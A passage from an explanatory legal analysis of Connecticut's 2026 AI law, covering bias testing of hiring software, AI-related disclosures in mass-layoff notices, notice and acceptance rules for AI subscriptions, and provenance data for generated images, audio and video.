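Her greater difficulty may be finding out that software rejected her. The insurer does not have to tell applicants about its tool until October 1, 2027, about three weeks after her deadline for filing a complaint with the commission.

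### A two-year-old test that showed a gap

Suppose the insurer tested its software in November 2024 on 800 past applications for jobs as claims handlers, half of them from people aged 50 or over. The software passed 30% of the younger group and 18% of the older group. It had no data on applicants' ages, since Connecticut generally prohibits employers from asking for age or graduation dates on an initial application, but it gave lower scores to people with very long work histories. The insurer filed the results and made no changes.

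The table compares that record with what the insurer might have had if it had acted on the test.

| What the commission or court may consider | The 2024 test alone | If the insurer had fixed the software and retested it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Large enough to reveal a substantial gap | Same method, so the results are comparable |
| Efficacy | Found the problem but prevented nothing | The fix nearly closed the gap |
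| Recency | Two years old | Two months old |
| Scope | Age only, for one type of job | Age, race and sex, for every job the software screens |
| Results | 30% of younger and 18% of older applicants passed | 29% and 27% passed |
| Response | None | The insurer stopped scoring the length of work histories |

The 2024 test alone would probably help the rejected applicant more than the insurer, because it shows that the insurer knew the software disadvantaged older people and kept using it. If she claims intentional discrimination, she can argue that the insurer accepted that disadvantage, although the test doesn't prove why the software rejected her.

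The insurer could reply that the test is outdated because the vendor has since updated the software. This might weaken the test as evidence of what happened in November 2026, but the insurer would then have no evidence that the gap had closed.

The second record would be much more useful to the insurer because it would show an effort to avoid discrimination and, perhaps more importantly, little remaining difference between the two groups. The applicant could still win if she had other evidence, such as a recruiter's email saying she was too old.

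The enacted text says only that the commission or court "may consider evidence" of testing. The April version required them to consider any "lack of evidence" of testing, which addressed the concern that an employer might conclude it is safer never to test. An alert in National Law Review describes the April wording as part of the law, and BABL AI, an auditing firm with a commercial interest in testing, also writes that courts must consider the absence of such evidence.

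An employer that avoids testing its software still takes a risk. The Act does not stop a worker from pointing out that the employer never checked the software, and the worker's lawyer could look for the same gap in the employer's hiring records. The insurer would probably have been better off not testing than ignoring the results, but best off fixing the problem.

### What lawyers advised on testing

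The Act does not specify how old a bias test can be before it loses its value. Lawyers and consultants generally advised employers to test more than once. *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment* (King and Ray, 2026) recommends regular bias testing and suggests that independent audits may be the "gold standard" for defending a tool. Boudjalis says employers that test before and during use will be in a stronger position. Schwartz advises employers to find out how often vendors update their products, which matters because a test of last year's version may reveal little about the current one.

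Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law* (2026) recommends "rigorous, documented" testing before employers use a tool. Schwartz also tells employers to record what they did to correct any problems, a record that would have mattered more for the Hartford insurer than the test itself.

Proskauer's blog Law and the Workplace (2026) suggests that employers could instead use products the developer has tested. This would be cheaper, but a test on other companies' applicants might not show how the software treats the insurer's own applicants. The commission or court could give the test less weight because of its scope.

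There was less advice on legal privilege, which generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Proskauer recommends preparing for the Act "ideally with the assistance of counsel" but does not discuss whether test results would be privileged. King and Ray recommend documentation, as does Schwartz, but they do not address the question either.

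An employer that asks its lawyers to arrange a test may have a better claim to keep the analysis confidential, but privilege would not normally protect the underlying hiring data. The employer also cannot expect to use a favorable test as evidence while keeping the rest of the same analysis secret. Before testing begins, the employer would be sensible to decide which work is for legal advice and which records it may later want to show the commission.

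### Vendor contracts and indemnities

Djuric (2026) writes in *Connecticut* that employers cannot avoid liability by attributing a decision to an AI system, even one provided by a third party. In *What Employers Should Know About Connecticut’s New AI Laws*, Summa (2026) advises employers to make sure vendors' methods guard against unintentional bias and to consider adding a human check.

An employer can ask the vendor for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the employer for specified losses, such as the cost of defending and settling a discrimination claim. Schwartz advises employers to negotiate "responsibility allocations" and to require bias testing and remediation in their contracts, which comes close to recommending an indemnity.

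An indemnity from the vendor would not affect the rejected applicant's claim against the insurer. Section 8 lets a vendor take over an employer's notice duties, but nothing in the Act lets it take over the employer's liability for discrimination. The insurer would have to answer her complaint and then seek reimbursement from the vendor.

A vendor might cap its indemnity or exclude losses caused by the customer's own settings. It might refuse to pay if the customer knew about a problem and kept using the product, which would leave the Hartford insurer without cover when it most needed it. An employer should therefore negotiate access to test results and a commitment from the vendor to fix problems, along with any indemnity.

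### Testing without a safe harbor

The committee report described testing as "a defense against discrimination claims," intended to encourage responsible behavior. That overstated the April text, which only required the commission or court to consider evidence of testing. The enacted version lets them decide whether to consider it.

Employers can reasonably object that they may pay for a test, act on the results and still be held liable. CBIA's *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* warned in April that testing "does not eliminate liability," and CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) listed increased litigation risk among its concerns. Fisher Phillips agrees that the provision is not a safe harbor but calls it a meaningful incentive.

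A full safe harbor could have defeated an applicant's claim because the employer had tested its software, even if the software did discriminate against her. Under the current wording, the commission or court can give the employer credit for a good test and still consider what happened to the applicant.

Lawyers disagree about what that credit could be. Boudjalis and Ogletree Deakins call testing a "mitigating factor," which could suggest that it only reduces the consequences after an employer has lost. King and Ray say it is relevant to whether the employer is liable. The Connecticut General Assembly's research office supports King and Ray's reading, writing in its analysis that the commission or court may consider the evidence when determining whether discrimination occurred. The Act does not use the term "mitigating factor" or limit the evidence to decisions about the remedy.

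Testing also remains voluntary. SB 435 would require a yearly bias audit, but FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it was added to the Senate calendar on April 20.

The voluntary verification program that section 33 of the Act creates from July 2027 is separate from employers' own bias tests. Under this pilot, state-approved organizations will assess AI models against safety standards. Evidence of a model's approval is admissible "solely" in private suits over personal injury or property damage, so an employer probably could not use it to answer a discrimination complaint. An ordinary bias test, which needs no state approval, would be more useful.

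## Employers planning mass layoffs

Section 26 of the Act applies to employers that notify Connecticut's Labor Department of a mass layoff or plant closing under federal law. Since October 1, 2026, they have also had to disclose whether the job losses are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence" or to "another technological change."

An employer must answer even if its layoffs are unrelated to AI. Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* likewise stresses that the duty applies to every mass layoff that meets the federal test. Section 26 does not prevent or delay a layoff, and it requires disclosure only to the department, not to the workers losing their jobs.

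### Which employers must answer

Section 26 adds no size threshold to the federal rules on who must serve this notice, known as a WARN notice. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page, an employer with at least 100 full-time workers must give 60 days' notice if one of these events occurs within a 30-day period:

| Event | Full-time workers who lose their jobs | Share of the site's workforce |
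|---|---|---|
| Closing a facility or an operating unit | 50 or more | Any |
| Mass layoff of fewer than 500 people | 50 to 499 | At least 33% |
| Mass layoff of 500 people or more | 500 or more | Any |

Suppose a software company has 200 full-time employees at a single site in Stamford and lays off 80 of them after a merger. That is 40% of the site, so the company must serve a WARN notice and answer the question. If the site had 300 employees, the same 80 layoffs would be 27%, and the company would not have to serve a notice unless the 80 people made up an operating unit that it was closing, such as its customer support department.

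Several small layoffs can count together if they reach a threshold within 90 days, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. But an employer that shifts support work to a chatbot and doesn't replace the people who leave doesn't have to answer, because it lays nobody off. The department's records won't include jobs lost this way or jobs lost at smaller companies.

### When the duty began

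A company that served notice on October 1, 2026, had to answer the question and, if it gave the full 60 days, could begin its layoffs on November 30. A company that served notice a day earlier could begin on November 29 without answering, and section 26 does not require it to add an answer later.

Most large layoffs in October and November 2026 would therefore not have required an answer. Federal law allows shorter notice in some circumstances, such as a sudden business problem the employer could not reasonably have foreseen. An employer that gave this shorter notice in October had to answer even if the layoffs took place the same month.

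### Layoffs with more than one cause

The question is hard for the Stamford company to answer because the merger is an obvious reason for the layoffs but may not be the only one. Suppose 30 of the 80 jobs are in customer support and the other 50 are in finance, payroll and sales, where the merged companies had people doing the same work. Before the merger, the Stamford company had budgeted for savings from a support chatbot.

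Connecticut's phrase "related to" is broad. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, uses narrower wording. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* describes a duty to disclose layoffs "caused by" AI or other automated technology. Brightmine describes the Connecticut test as covering layoffs that are "the result of" technology, which is narrower than the enacted text.

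The difference could change the Stamford company's answer, depending on what its records show:

| What the records show | Answer if the test were "caused by" | Answer under "related to" |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancelled the chatbot before the merger and never used it | No | Probably no |
| Managers chose the 30 support jobs because the chatbot was already handling half of all enquiries | Yes for those 30 | Yes |
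| The merger would have eliminated all 80 jobs, but the company counted the chatbot's savings toward the same cost target | Probably no | Probably yes |
| The payroll jobs went because the merged company moved to a single payroll system | Unclear, because the merger led to the move | Probably yes, as "another technological change" |

The payroll example shows how much the term "technological change" could cover. Mergers often involve combining computer systems, so a company could have to answer yes even if it had never bought an AI product. The Act defines artificial intelligence but not "technological change."

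"Related to" must have some limit. Nearly every large company uses AI somewhere, so if any connection counted, nearly every employer would answer yes and the department would learn little. A workable test would be whether the technology influenced how many jobs the company cut or which ones. The chatbot's savings would count under that test if they affected the number of layoffs, but an email assistant used by the human resources department would not.

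It is also unclear whether a chatbot that has not launched counts as the employer's "use" of AI. An employer could argue that it does not use a product until it switches it on, but then a company could answer no just because it laid off staff shortly before the replacement system started. If the Stamford company had a contract and a launch date for its chatbot, the safer answer would be yes.

A company might also use AI to choose whom to dismiss. If it used software to score its employees and laid off the 80 with the lowest scores, the layoffs would literally be related to its use of AI, even if no machine took over their work. The legislature probably had replacement in mind, but the wording isn't limited to that. Such an employer would be sensible to explain how it used the software, especially since the Act's discrimination amendments already apply to it.

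An employer might also cut jobs because it has lost business to its customers' use of AI. A translation agency whose clients have switched to free software might have to answer yes even if its own use of AI did not cause the layoffs, because "another technological change" can be read separately from "the employer's use."

### Who decides, and what record to keep

Law firms' notes on section 26 mostly restate it. For example, Nixon Peabody's *Connecticut's new AI legislation* (2026) puts "related" in quotation marks in its summary of the duty, and Ogletree Deakins explains the link to the federal rules. There is little published advice on who should decide the answer or what record the employer should keep.

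The closest thing to advice on complying with section 26 comes from Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney and chief executive of Guardian HR. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), he says that a human should make the final decision on any dismissal and document the reason. He was describing the regulation he would like to see, but a record of the reasons would also be useful under section 26.

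The Labor Department requires an authorized representative of the employer to sign the WARN notice. At the Stamford company, the signer might be a human resources manager who knows about the merger but has never seen the chatbot's budget. That manager should at least ask the finance and technology departments before answering.

A useful record could fit on one page and list the groups of jobs the company is cutting, the reason for each, any technology expected to take over some of the work, and the people who supplied the information. The company should write it before serving the notice, because an explanation written after a dispute begins will be less convincing. It should also compare its answer with what it has told investors. A company would have trouble explaining why it answered no in the same month it told shareholders that AI had allowed it to reduce its support staff.

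### The Labor Department's form

Section 26 requires employers to make the disclosure "in a form and manner prescribed by the Labor Commissioner." The commissioner does not appear to have published such a form by the end of November 2026. On its WARN page, the Connecticut Department of Labor still told employers to send a signed letter on company letterhead by email or post. The letter was to include the site's address, the dates, the number of affected workers and contact details, and the page did not mention AI.

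An employer would have a weak argument that it has no duty until the commissioner prescribes a form, because section 26 took effect on October 1 and does not make the duty depend on the form. Answering also takes almost no effort. The Stamford company could add two sentences to its letter: "These layoffs follow our merger and are related in part to our use of artificial intelligence. About 30 of the 80 jobs are in customer support, where a chatbot now handles some enquiries."

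Without the form, it is also unclear where employers would give their answer. The law firm Paul Hastings reads section 26 as adding information to the WARN notice itself, but the commissioner could instead require a separate document. The choice could affect who sees the answer, because the Connecticut Department of Labor's *Connecticut Labor Market Information* site links to a public library of WARN notices. An answer in the notice would probably become public, but one on a separate form might not.

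A form could also specify how employers should answer when only some of the layoffs involve technology. Without one, if the Stamford company answered only "yes," readers could think a chatbot had replaced all 80 people.

### Missing and false answers

Section 26 sets no penalty for a missing or false answer and does not treat either as an unfair trade practice. The Attorney General could still try to use CUTPA, but he would have to persuade a court that a layoff notice is part of the employer's trade or commerce.

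An employer that violates the federal WARN Act can owe each affected worker up to 60 days' back pay, and workers can sue in federal court, according to a Washington State Legislature bill report. If the Stamford company gave no notice, it could owe up to 60 days' pay to each of 80 people. But the AI question comes from state law, so a notice that left it unanswered would probably still be valid under federal law if it met every federal requirement.

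A false answer could still hurt the employer in another case. For example, if an older support worker later sued for age discrimination and the company responded that a chatbot had made her job unnecessary, her lawyer could use the "no" on the notice to argue that the company had changed its story. A deliberately false statement to a state agency might also break other laws, although section 26 does not mention any.

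### Filings since October 1

No count of employers' answers appears to be public. Larkin (2026), in *Cannondale to close HQ in Wilton, lay off 143*, reported on October 22 that the bicycle maker's Dutch parent company had told the department it would close the Wilton headquarters over the next year. If the company served the notice on or after October 1, it had to answer the question.

WLAD's *Two Connecticut Companies Announce More Than 200 Job Cuts* attributes the Cannondale closure to a global restructuring and a move to the West Coast. It also reports that S&S Worldwide, an arts and crafts supplier, is cutting 70 jobs in Colchester because of "business circumstances." Neither explanation mentions AI, but a company's answer to the department may differ from the reason it gives the press, and a restructuring can be related to a technological change.

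There will be few answers to study at first. WARN Firehose's *Connecticut Layoffs* (2025), from a private tracking service, counted seven notices in October 2025, affecting about 482 workers, and four in November, affecting about 364. At a similar rate in 2026, the department would receive only about a dozen notices in the first two months of the new duty.

The Act also requires a University of Connecticut institute to study how the state could track layoffs associated with AI and what data the Labor Department should collect. The institute's report is due by January 1, 2027, so it can use at most three months of employers' answers.

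### New York's experience

New York started collecting similar information before Connecticut. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul directed the state's labor department to gather more data from employers that file WARN notices. Littler described her proposal as requiring employers to disclose whether layoffs were related to their "use of artificial intelligence," which is close to the wording Connecticut later adopted. The resulting form instead refers to "technological innovation or automation," according to National Law Review.

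The question was a checkbox. An employer that ticks it must then select the technology, such as AI or robotics, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). New York generally requires notice 90 days before layoffs, instead of 60.

More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in the almost one year to the end of January 2026, and none ticked the box attributing the layoffs to technology, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*.

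One explanation is that AI had not yet caused mass layoffs in New York. According to Briefly, companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, so its effect on any particular layoff is hard to trace. The other explanation is that some employers did not report AI's role, perhaps because they feared harm to their reputations.

National figures make the second explanation more plausible. Giella reports figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas showing that employers across the country cited AI for 54,694 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025. The figure for the same months of 2026 was 142,393, or 21% of all cuts. These employers may not have laid off workers in New York, so the comparison does not prove that anyone there gave a false answer. Some companies may also exaggerate AI's role in public because investors like to hear about it.

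The checkbox makes the New York result harder to interpret, because an empty box could mean that the employer decided the answer was no or that it skipped the question. Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory, but Goldfarb told Giella that employers need clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer. Until then, he said, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Connecticut employers must disclose "whether" their layoffs are related to technology, which calls for an explicit yes or no. An employer may be more reluctant to write a false no than to leave a box empty, especially above a signature.

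A run of "no" answers in Connecticut would be much weaker evidence than the one in New York, at least initially. Suppose the true answer was "yes" for 5% of notices and every employer answered honestly. The chance that 160 notices would include no "yes" answers would be 0.95 to the power of 160, or less than one in 3,000. For 11 notices, it would be about 57%. It might take a year or more of Connecticut filings before the absence of "yes" answers suggested anything about AI or employers' honesty.

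### Whether Connecticut was first

Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reports that New York's checkbox for AI-related layoffs took effect in March 2025, about 19 months before Connecticut's duty began, and calls New York the first state to ask. Secure Privacy's *Connecticut Workplace AI Law 2026* calls Connecticut the first state to link an AI disclosure duty to mass layoff filings, which is wrong if duties created by an agency's form count.

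Connecticut may still have been the first to put the duty in a statute. New York's question appears to come from the labor department's form rather than a statute, since the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), introduced in January 2026, would add an AI disclosure duty to the state's WARN law. California's SB 951 became law four months after Connecticut's Act and does not take effect until July 2027. It will require the state to publish a quarterly summary of layoffs linked to technology, whereas section 26 does not require Connecticut's Labor Department to publish anything.

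## Companies that sell AI products by subscription

Section 1 of the Act would have covered any business that sells Connecticut residents a paid product containing AI, but the section never took effect. A second law repealed the section on June 2, 2026, and replaced it with a narrower rule for large producers of systems that generate images, audio or video. Since October 1, 2026, these producers have had to give subscribers a written notice of key terms and get their written acceptance before charging them.

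The narrower rule is section 46 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a consumer protection law that also covers event tickets, used cars and cannabis. According to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), the House passed it 145 to 5 on May 5, four days after passing SB 5, so legislators had voted to replace section 1 of SB 5 before the governor signed either bill. Public Act 26-100 also replaced section 33 of SB 5, on the voluntary verification program for AI models, and moved the program's start from July to October 2027.

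Some lawyers missed the repeal. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation part 3* (2026), published in September, describes the original rule and advises all companies that sell AI by subscription to update their sign-up and renewal disclosures. Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) lists the old and new rules as if both were in force. A small seller that followed either note may have redesigned its sign-up page unnecessarily.

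### Which sellers the rule covers

The rule applies to a company that does business in Connecticut and produces a generative AI system with more than one million monthly users. It applies only if consumers can use the system for personal purposes and the company offers it to them by subscription. The table compares the repealed and current rules for some hypothetical products.

| Product | Section 1 (repealed) | Section 46 (in force) |
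|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot with five million monthly users that can also create images | Covered | Covered |
| A fitness app with 300,000 monthly users and an AI coach that speaks | Covered | Not covered, because it has too few users |
| A film streaming service with 40 million monthly users that uses AI to recommend films | Covered | Probably not covered, because it recommends films and does not generate them |
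| The same chatbot, sold to a Hartford insurer for its staff | Not covered | Not covered |

Section 1 applied to any product that "uses or incorporates" AI. It would have covered a paid email account with an AI spam filter, whatever the size of the company selling it.

#### Chatbots that only write text

Section 46 defines a generative AI system as technology that uses machine learning to generate "images, audio or video", which leaves out text. A chatbot that generates pictures or speech meets this definition, but a text-only one may not.

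The definition also includes "any system utilizing deep learning, natural language processing" or similar techniques. These words probably give examples of technology that generates images, audio or video, since otherwise the first half of the definition would have little purpose. The legislature's research office summarizes the definition this way in OLR (2026). Read alone, the words would also cover text-only chatbots, and probably the streaming service's recommendations.

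Some evidence supports the broader reading. The notice must cover limits on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data by which AI companies measure usage, and on transcription, which turns speech into text. But an image generator can also have those limits, so the list does not settle the question. A company with a popular text-only chatbot would be safer giving the notice.

#### Apps built on another company's model

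If the fitness app grew to two million monthly users, its coverage could depend on who made the coach. The company would be covered if it had built the speaking coach itself. If it had licensed the voice model from another company, it could argue that it only built an app around the generative AI system and didn't "create, code or otherwise produce" it. The Attorney General could reply that the system is the whole coach, which the fitness company did produce, and Section 46 does not settle which reading is correct.

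The section also does not specify how to count users. It does not limit the one million users to paying customers or Connecticut residents, so a company with a large free service and a few thousand subscribers in the state should assume it is covered. A product that passes one million users only during a seasonal peak, such as a fitness app in January, is harder to classify.

#### Plans for businesses

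Section 46 protects only consumers, so it does not cover a plan sold to an employer. Its definition of a consumer, taken from the state's privacy statute, excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. Section 1 had no such exclusion and, unlike section 46, would have protected a self-employed illustrator in New Haven who bought the chatbot in her own name for work.

A seller usually can't tell whether an illustrator is buying a chatbot subscription for client work or personal use. The practical approach is to give the notice to everyone in Connecticut who buys a personal plan and omit it only for plans sold to organizations.

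### Notice, acceptance and payment

The provider has to take three steps in order:

1. It gives the consumer a written notice of the subscription's key terms.
2. The consumer tells the provider in writing that he or she accepts them.
3. The provider starts the subscription and collects the fee.

For a new subscription, the notice must contain enough material information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy or keep the plan. It must include any limits the provider may impose on quantity or quality, including limits based on the consumer's actions. It must also disclose whether the provider can choose to restrict, remove or degrade a function.

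The invented chatbot company might write: "This plan includes 500 images a month and 10 hours of transcription. At busy times we may give you slower responses or a less capable model. We may suspend image creation if you break our content rules. We may also change or remove any feature during your subscription."

The first three sentences describe limits, and the last discloses the provider's discretion. A notice that said only "usage limits apply" would probably not be enough, since it would not help anyone decide whether the plan was worth the price. Providers that change their limits with demand may not have one number to give, but they could state a usual range and explain what lowers the limits.

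Section 46 does not require a particular screen, button wording or process for the consumer's acceptance, according to Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026). A box that the buyer ticks beside the notice would probably be enough, because the law generally treats electronic records as writing. A small-print link to the full terms of service under the payment button would be riskier, since the buyer might never see the limits.

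The April draft in Connecticut General Assembly's *sSB5 File No. 338* (2026) would have let the Commissioner of Consumer Protection prescribe the form of the notice, so Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) told companies to watch for regulations from the commissioner. Neither section 1 as enacted nor section 46 gives the commissioner that power.

Many people buy subscriptions through an app store. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* suggests that stores may have to make sure product pages carry the disclosures. An app store that did not produce the AI system isn't a provider under section 46, so the legal duty stays with the chatbot company. That company must either get the store's cooperation or show the notice in its own app before the customer reaches the store's payment screen. It also needs a record of what each customer accepted and when.

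As under section 1, only the Attorney General can enforce the rule. Section 46 gives companies no period to correct violations. The 60-day period that PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits* mentions applies to the Act's employment rules.

### Whether subscriptions can still renew automatically

Section 46 prohibits a provider from renewing a subscription, or collecting the renewal fee, without notice and acceptance. If a New Haven resident bought an annual plan for the chatbot on January 15, 2026, the rule did not apply when she signed up, but it applies when the plan renews on January 15, 2027.

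A renewal notice has to include less. The provider must state any limits on use, and any discretion to reduce or remove functions, that are new or have changed since the previous term. If a provider planned to cut a subscriber's allowance from 500 images a month to 300, it would have to tell her and get her written acceptance before taking the renewal payment. If she ignored the message, the provider could not charge her, though it could presumably move her to a free version.

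The harder case is a renewal on exactly the same terms, where neither item on the list applies.

One notice and one acceptance at sign-up might cover every later renewal until something changes, because Section 46 requires only that the provider "has provided" a notice and that the consumer "has accepted" the terms. This reading would explain why the list for renewals contains only changes.

That argument is stronger for someone who signed up after October 1, 2026, than for the New Haven resident. She accepted the company's terms in January 2026, when it did not have to describe its usage limits or its discretion. Unless the sign-up page described them anyway, she has never received the notice that section 46 requires, and the company would need to send one before her first renewal under the rule.

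The other view is that every renewal needs its own notice and acceptance. Section 46 sets separate contents for the notice "in the case of a subscription renewal", which suggests that the sign-up notice is not enough. The contents are also only a minimum, so a renewal notice with no changes to report would still have to disclose the key terms, and the subscriber would still have to accept them.

This stricter reading fits the wording better, but it would end what most people call automatic renewal for the products covered, because a subscriber who did nothing would lose the service. Section 46 never mentions automatic renewal, and it would be odd for the legislature to abolish a common practice without naming it.

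Published commentary tends to support the strict reading but does not address renewals on unchanged terms. Subscription Insider, a trade publication, says providers cannot renew a covered subscription or charge for it without the notice and acceptance. Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026), from the law firm Covington & Burling, also describes both as requirements for renewals. It notes that the rule covers more than automatic renewals, so it also applies when a customer actively chooses to renew for another year.

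Under Connecticut's general law on automatic renewals, by contrast, a subscription continues if the customer ignores the annual reminder. Businesses have had to send these reminders and make cancellation easier since July 1, 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Highlights New "Click to Cancel" Consumer Protections* (2026). Each reminder must identify the subscription, the amount and frequency of the charges, and how to cancel, according to Subscription Insider's *Connecticut AG Warns Businesses It Will Enforce Subscription Cancellation Rules*.

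Federal law does not require new acceptance at each renewal either. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires a seller to disclose the material terms and obtain informed consent before it first charges for an automatically renewing online subscription. The Federal Trade Commission tried to add more detailed "click to cancel" rules, but a court rejected them because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis, according to Inside Investigator's *Click to cancel rule to protect consumers from auto renewal of subscriptions*.

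The cautious course is to ask for acceptance at every renewal. For annual plans, the company could include the request in the reminder it already has to send. The burden is larger for monthly plans, whose subscribers would have to accept 12 times a year. The problem also arose first with monthly plans, because nearly every monthly subscriber in Connecticut reached a renewal by the end of October 2026, well before the New Haven resident's annual plan renewed.

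The ban on collecting fees may also affect annual plans that customers pay for monthly, because it covers fees for an initial subscription. If the New Haven resident had agreed in January 2026 to pay in 12 installments, the ban, read literally, would stop the company from collecting the October installment until it had sent her a notice and she had accepted. A court might hesitate to apply the ban to a contract made months before the rule took effect, but section 46 has no exception for existing subscriptions.

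### What providers changed before October 1

No AI provider appears to have publicly announced new terms or a new sign-up page for Connecticut before October 1, 2026. The Attorney General's September advisory on new consumer rights did not mention the rule, so subscribers had little reason to look for such changes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, does not seem to have revised its general terms for SB 5. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on October 8, 2025. *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, still gave that date for a copy recorded on October 21, 2026.

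This is weak evidence about compliance. A provider could put the notice on its payment page or in an email without changing its terms, and people outside Connecticut might never see the notice. A provider could also have decided that its existing sign-up page disclosed enough.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

A proposed class action over Claude, which PYMNTS reported on in June 2026, shows the kind of problem the rule addresses. Karl Kahn, a subscriber from Washington, D.C., alleged that two Claude plans had confusing usage limits and that Anthropic changed the limits without properly telling subscribers. One plan cost $100 a month and offered five times the allowance of the cheaper Claude Pro plan. The other cost $200 and offered 20 times the Pro allowance. Kahn said that one five-hour session on the $200 plan used 15% of his weekly allowance.

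A buyer cannot judge a promise of "20 times" the basic allowance without knowing the size of that allowance and whether a weekly cap also applies. Laws on automatic renewal deal mainly with price and cancellation rather than usage limits. Section 46 requires covered providers to disclose such limits before the sale.

The rule would not have helped Kahn, because he does not live in Connecticut. He upgraded for heavy coding work, and a Connecticut resident who did so for a business would not count as a consumer.

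Section 46 also does little about changes during a subscription. A provider that has disclosed that it may reduce a plan's limits can do so the next day, and it does not have to tell subscribers until they renew. An annual subscriber could therefore wait almost a year for notice, compared with a month at most for a monthly subscriber. If the provider imposed a kind of limit that it had never disclosed, the Attorney General could argue that the original notice was incomplete.

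Providers have reason to want the freedom to adjust their usage limits. PYMNTS estimates that one heavy coding session on a $200 plan can use computing power worth $600 to $1,500 at the prices Anthropic charges software developers. A company that could not adjust its limits might have to raise prices for everyone. But section 46 doesn't stop a company from adjusting them, and having to describe the limits in advance is a modest burden.

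The stronger objection to the original rule was that it covered too much. Section 1 would have required the streaming service to get written acceptance from every Connecticut subscriber because its software recommends films, a feature few people consider when deciding whether to subscribe. Customers who had to accept similar notices for email, music and exercise apps would soon have stopped reading them, including notices about chatbot limits that could cost them money.

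The replacement avoids most of that, but its threshold leaves out small sellers even when their limits are just as unclear. An image generator with 900,000 monthly users can sell a plan without explaining when the service will slow down or stop. Its customers would have to rely on CUTPA's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

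## Companies whose systems generate images, audio or video

Section 15 of the Act requires the producers of popular image, audio and video generators to embed data about the content's origin in what they generate, but it does not require a visible label. The section took effect on October 1, 2026, as WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut's New Omnibus AI Law* (2026) correctly notes; Faegre Drinker (2026) gives a date one year too late. It covers many of the same companies as the subscription rule, but also applies to free products.

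### Which producers the section covers

Section 15 applies to a company that "creates, codes or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that has more than one million users a month and is publicly accessible to Connecticut residents for personal use. Government agencies are exempt.

The million users can be anywhere, because the text does not limit the count to Connecticut. The state has only about 3.6 million residents, so counting only users there would exempt nearly every product. A generator with 1.2 million users worldwide and 4,000 in Connecticut has to comply.

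Who counts as a user is less clear for a product with several functions. If three million people use a chatbot each month and only 400,000 of them ask it for pictures, the answer depends on whether the "system" is the whole chatbot or the image tool inside it. The whole chatbot seems the more natural reading when people reach both through the same account. California's original law counted "visitors or users", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Connecticut counts only users, so people who just browse a gallery on the generator's website probably don't count.

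The marking duty in section 15 covers only audio, images, video and combinations of them, so the maker of a text-only chatbot doesn't have to mark its output. If a chatbot writes a speech and reads it aloud, its maker has to mark the recording but not the written version.

### How provenance data works

The Connecticut General Assembly defined provenance data as data that help verify a file's authenticity, origin or modification history. The data can be in the content or in its metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound.

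The Act names one technical standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. The standard uses signed metadata, which works roughly as follows for an image:

1. The generator's software writes a record, called a manifest, that can name the tool and give the time of creation.
2. The software calculates a digital fingerprint of the image, includes it in the record and signs the record with a secret key.
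3. The signed record travels inside the image file.
4. Anyone with compatible software can check the signature to learn who issued the record, and check the fingerprint to learn whether the image has changed since.

Editing programs that follow the standard can add signed records of their own, which gives the file a history.

The signature makes it hard to pass off a false record as genuine, but it does not stop anyone from removing the record. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata. Uploading, resizing or converting an image can also remove the metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

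An invisible watermark is more likely than a signed record to survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) describes the best-known example, Google's SynthID, as a signal embedded in the image. But a watermark usually carries less information than a signed record, and OpenAI warns on a help page that compression, cropping and added noise can degrade the watermark. Some companies therefore use both.

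### The two duties

The first duty is to include provenance data in any image, audio or video that the system creates or materially alters, "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". The company must include the data in a way that lets a consumer assess whether its system created or altered the content. The second duty is to use commercially and technically reasonable methods to make the data difficult to tamper with, remove or separate from the content.

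Unlike California, Connecticut does not require companies to offer a free checking tool (Morrison Foerster, 2026). But consumers can't use a watermark to assess content if only the company can read it, so a company that relies on one would probably have to offer some way to check it. A company that uses the C2PA standard could point consumers to existing software.

The Act also does not make the C2PA standard compulsory, according to Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* (2026). This reading is more likely than the alternative because the second duty is to use reasonable methods, and the standard may not suit every kind of file. However, the duty refers to methods "including, but not limited to," the standard, which could mean that every company must use it among other methods. Morrison Foerster still advises companies to align with the standard, which is sensible for any company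 that wants the protection of using a method named in the Act.

That protection may be incomplete. The standard makes tampering easy to detect, but signed metadata on its own is easy to remove. A company that used only signed metadata could argue that the legislature had chosen that method, and the Attorney General could reply that adding a watermark was also reasonable.

#### What "reasonable" asks a company to show

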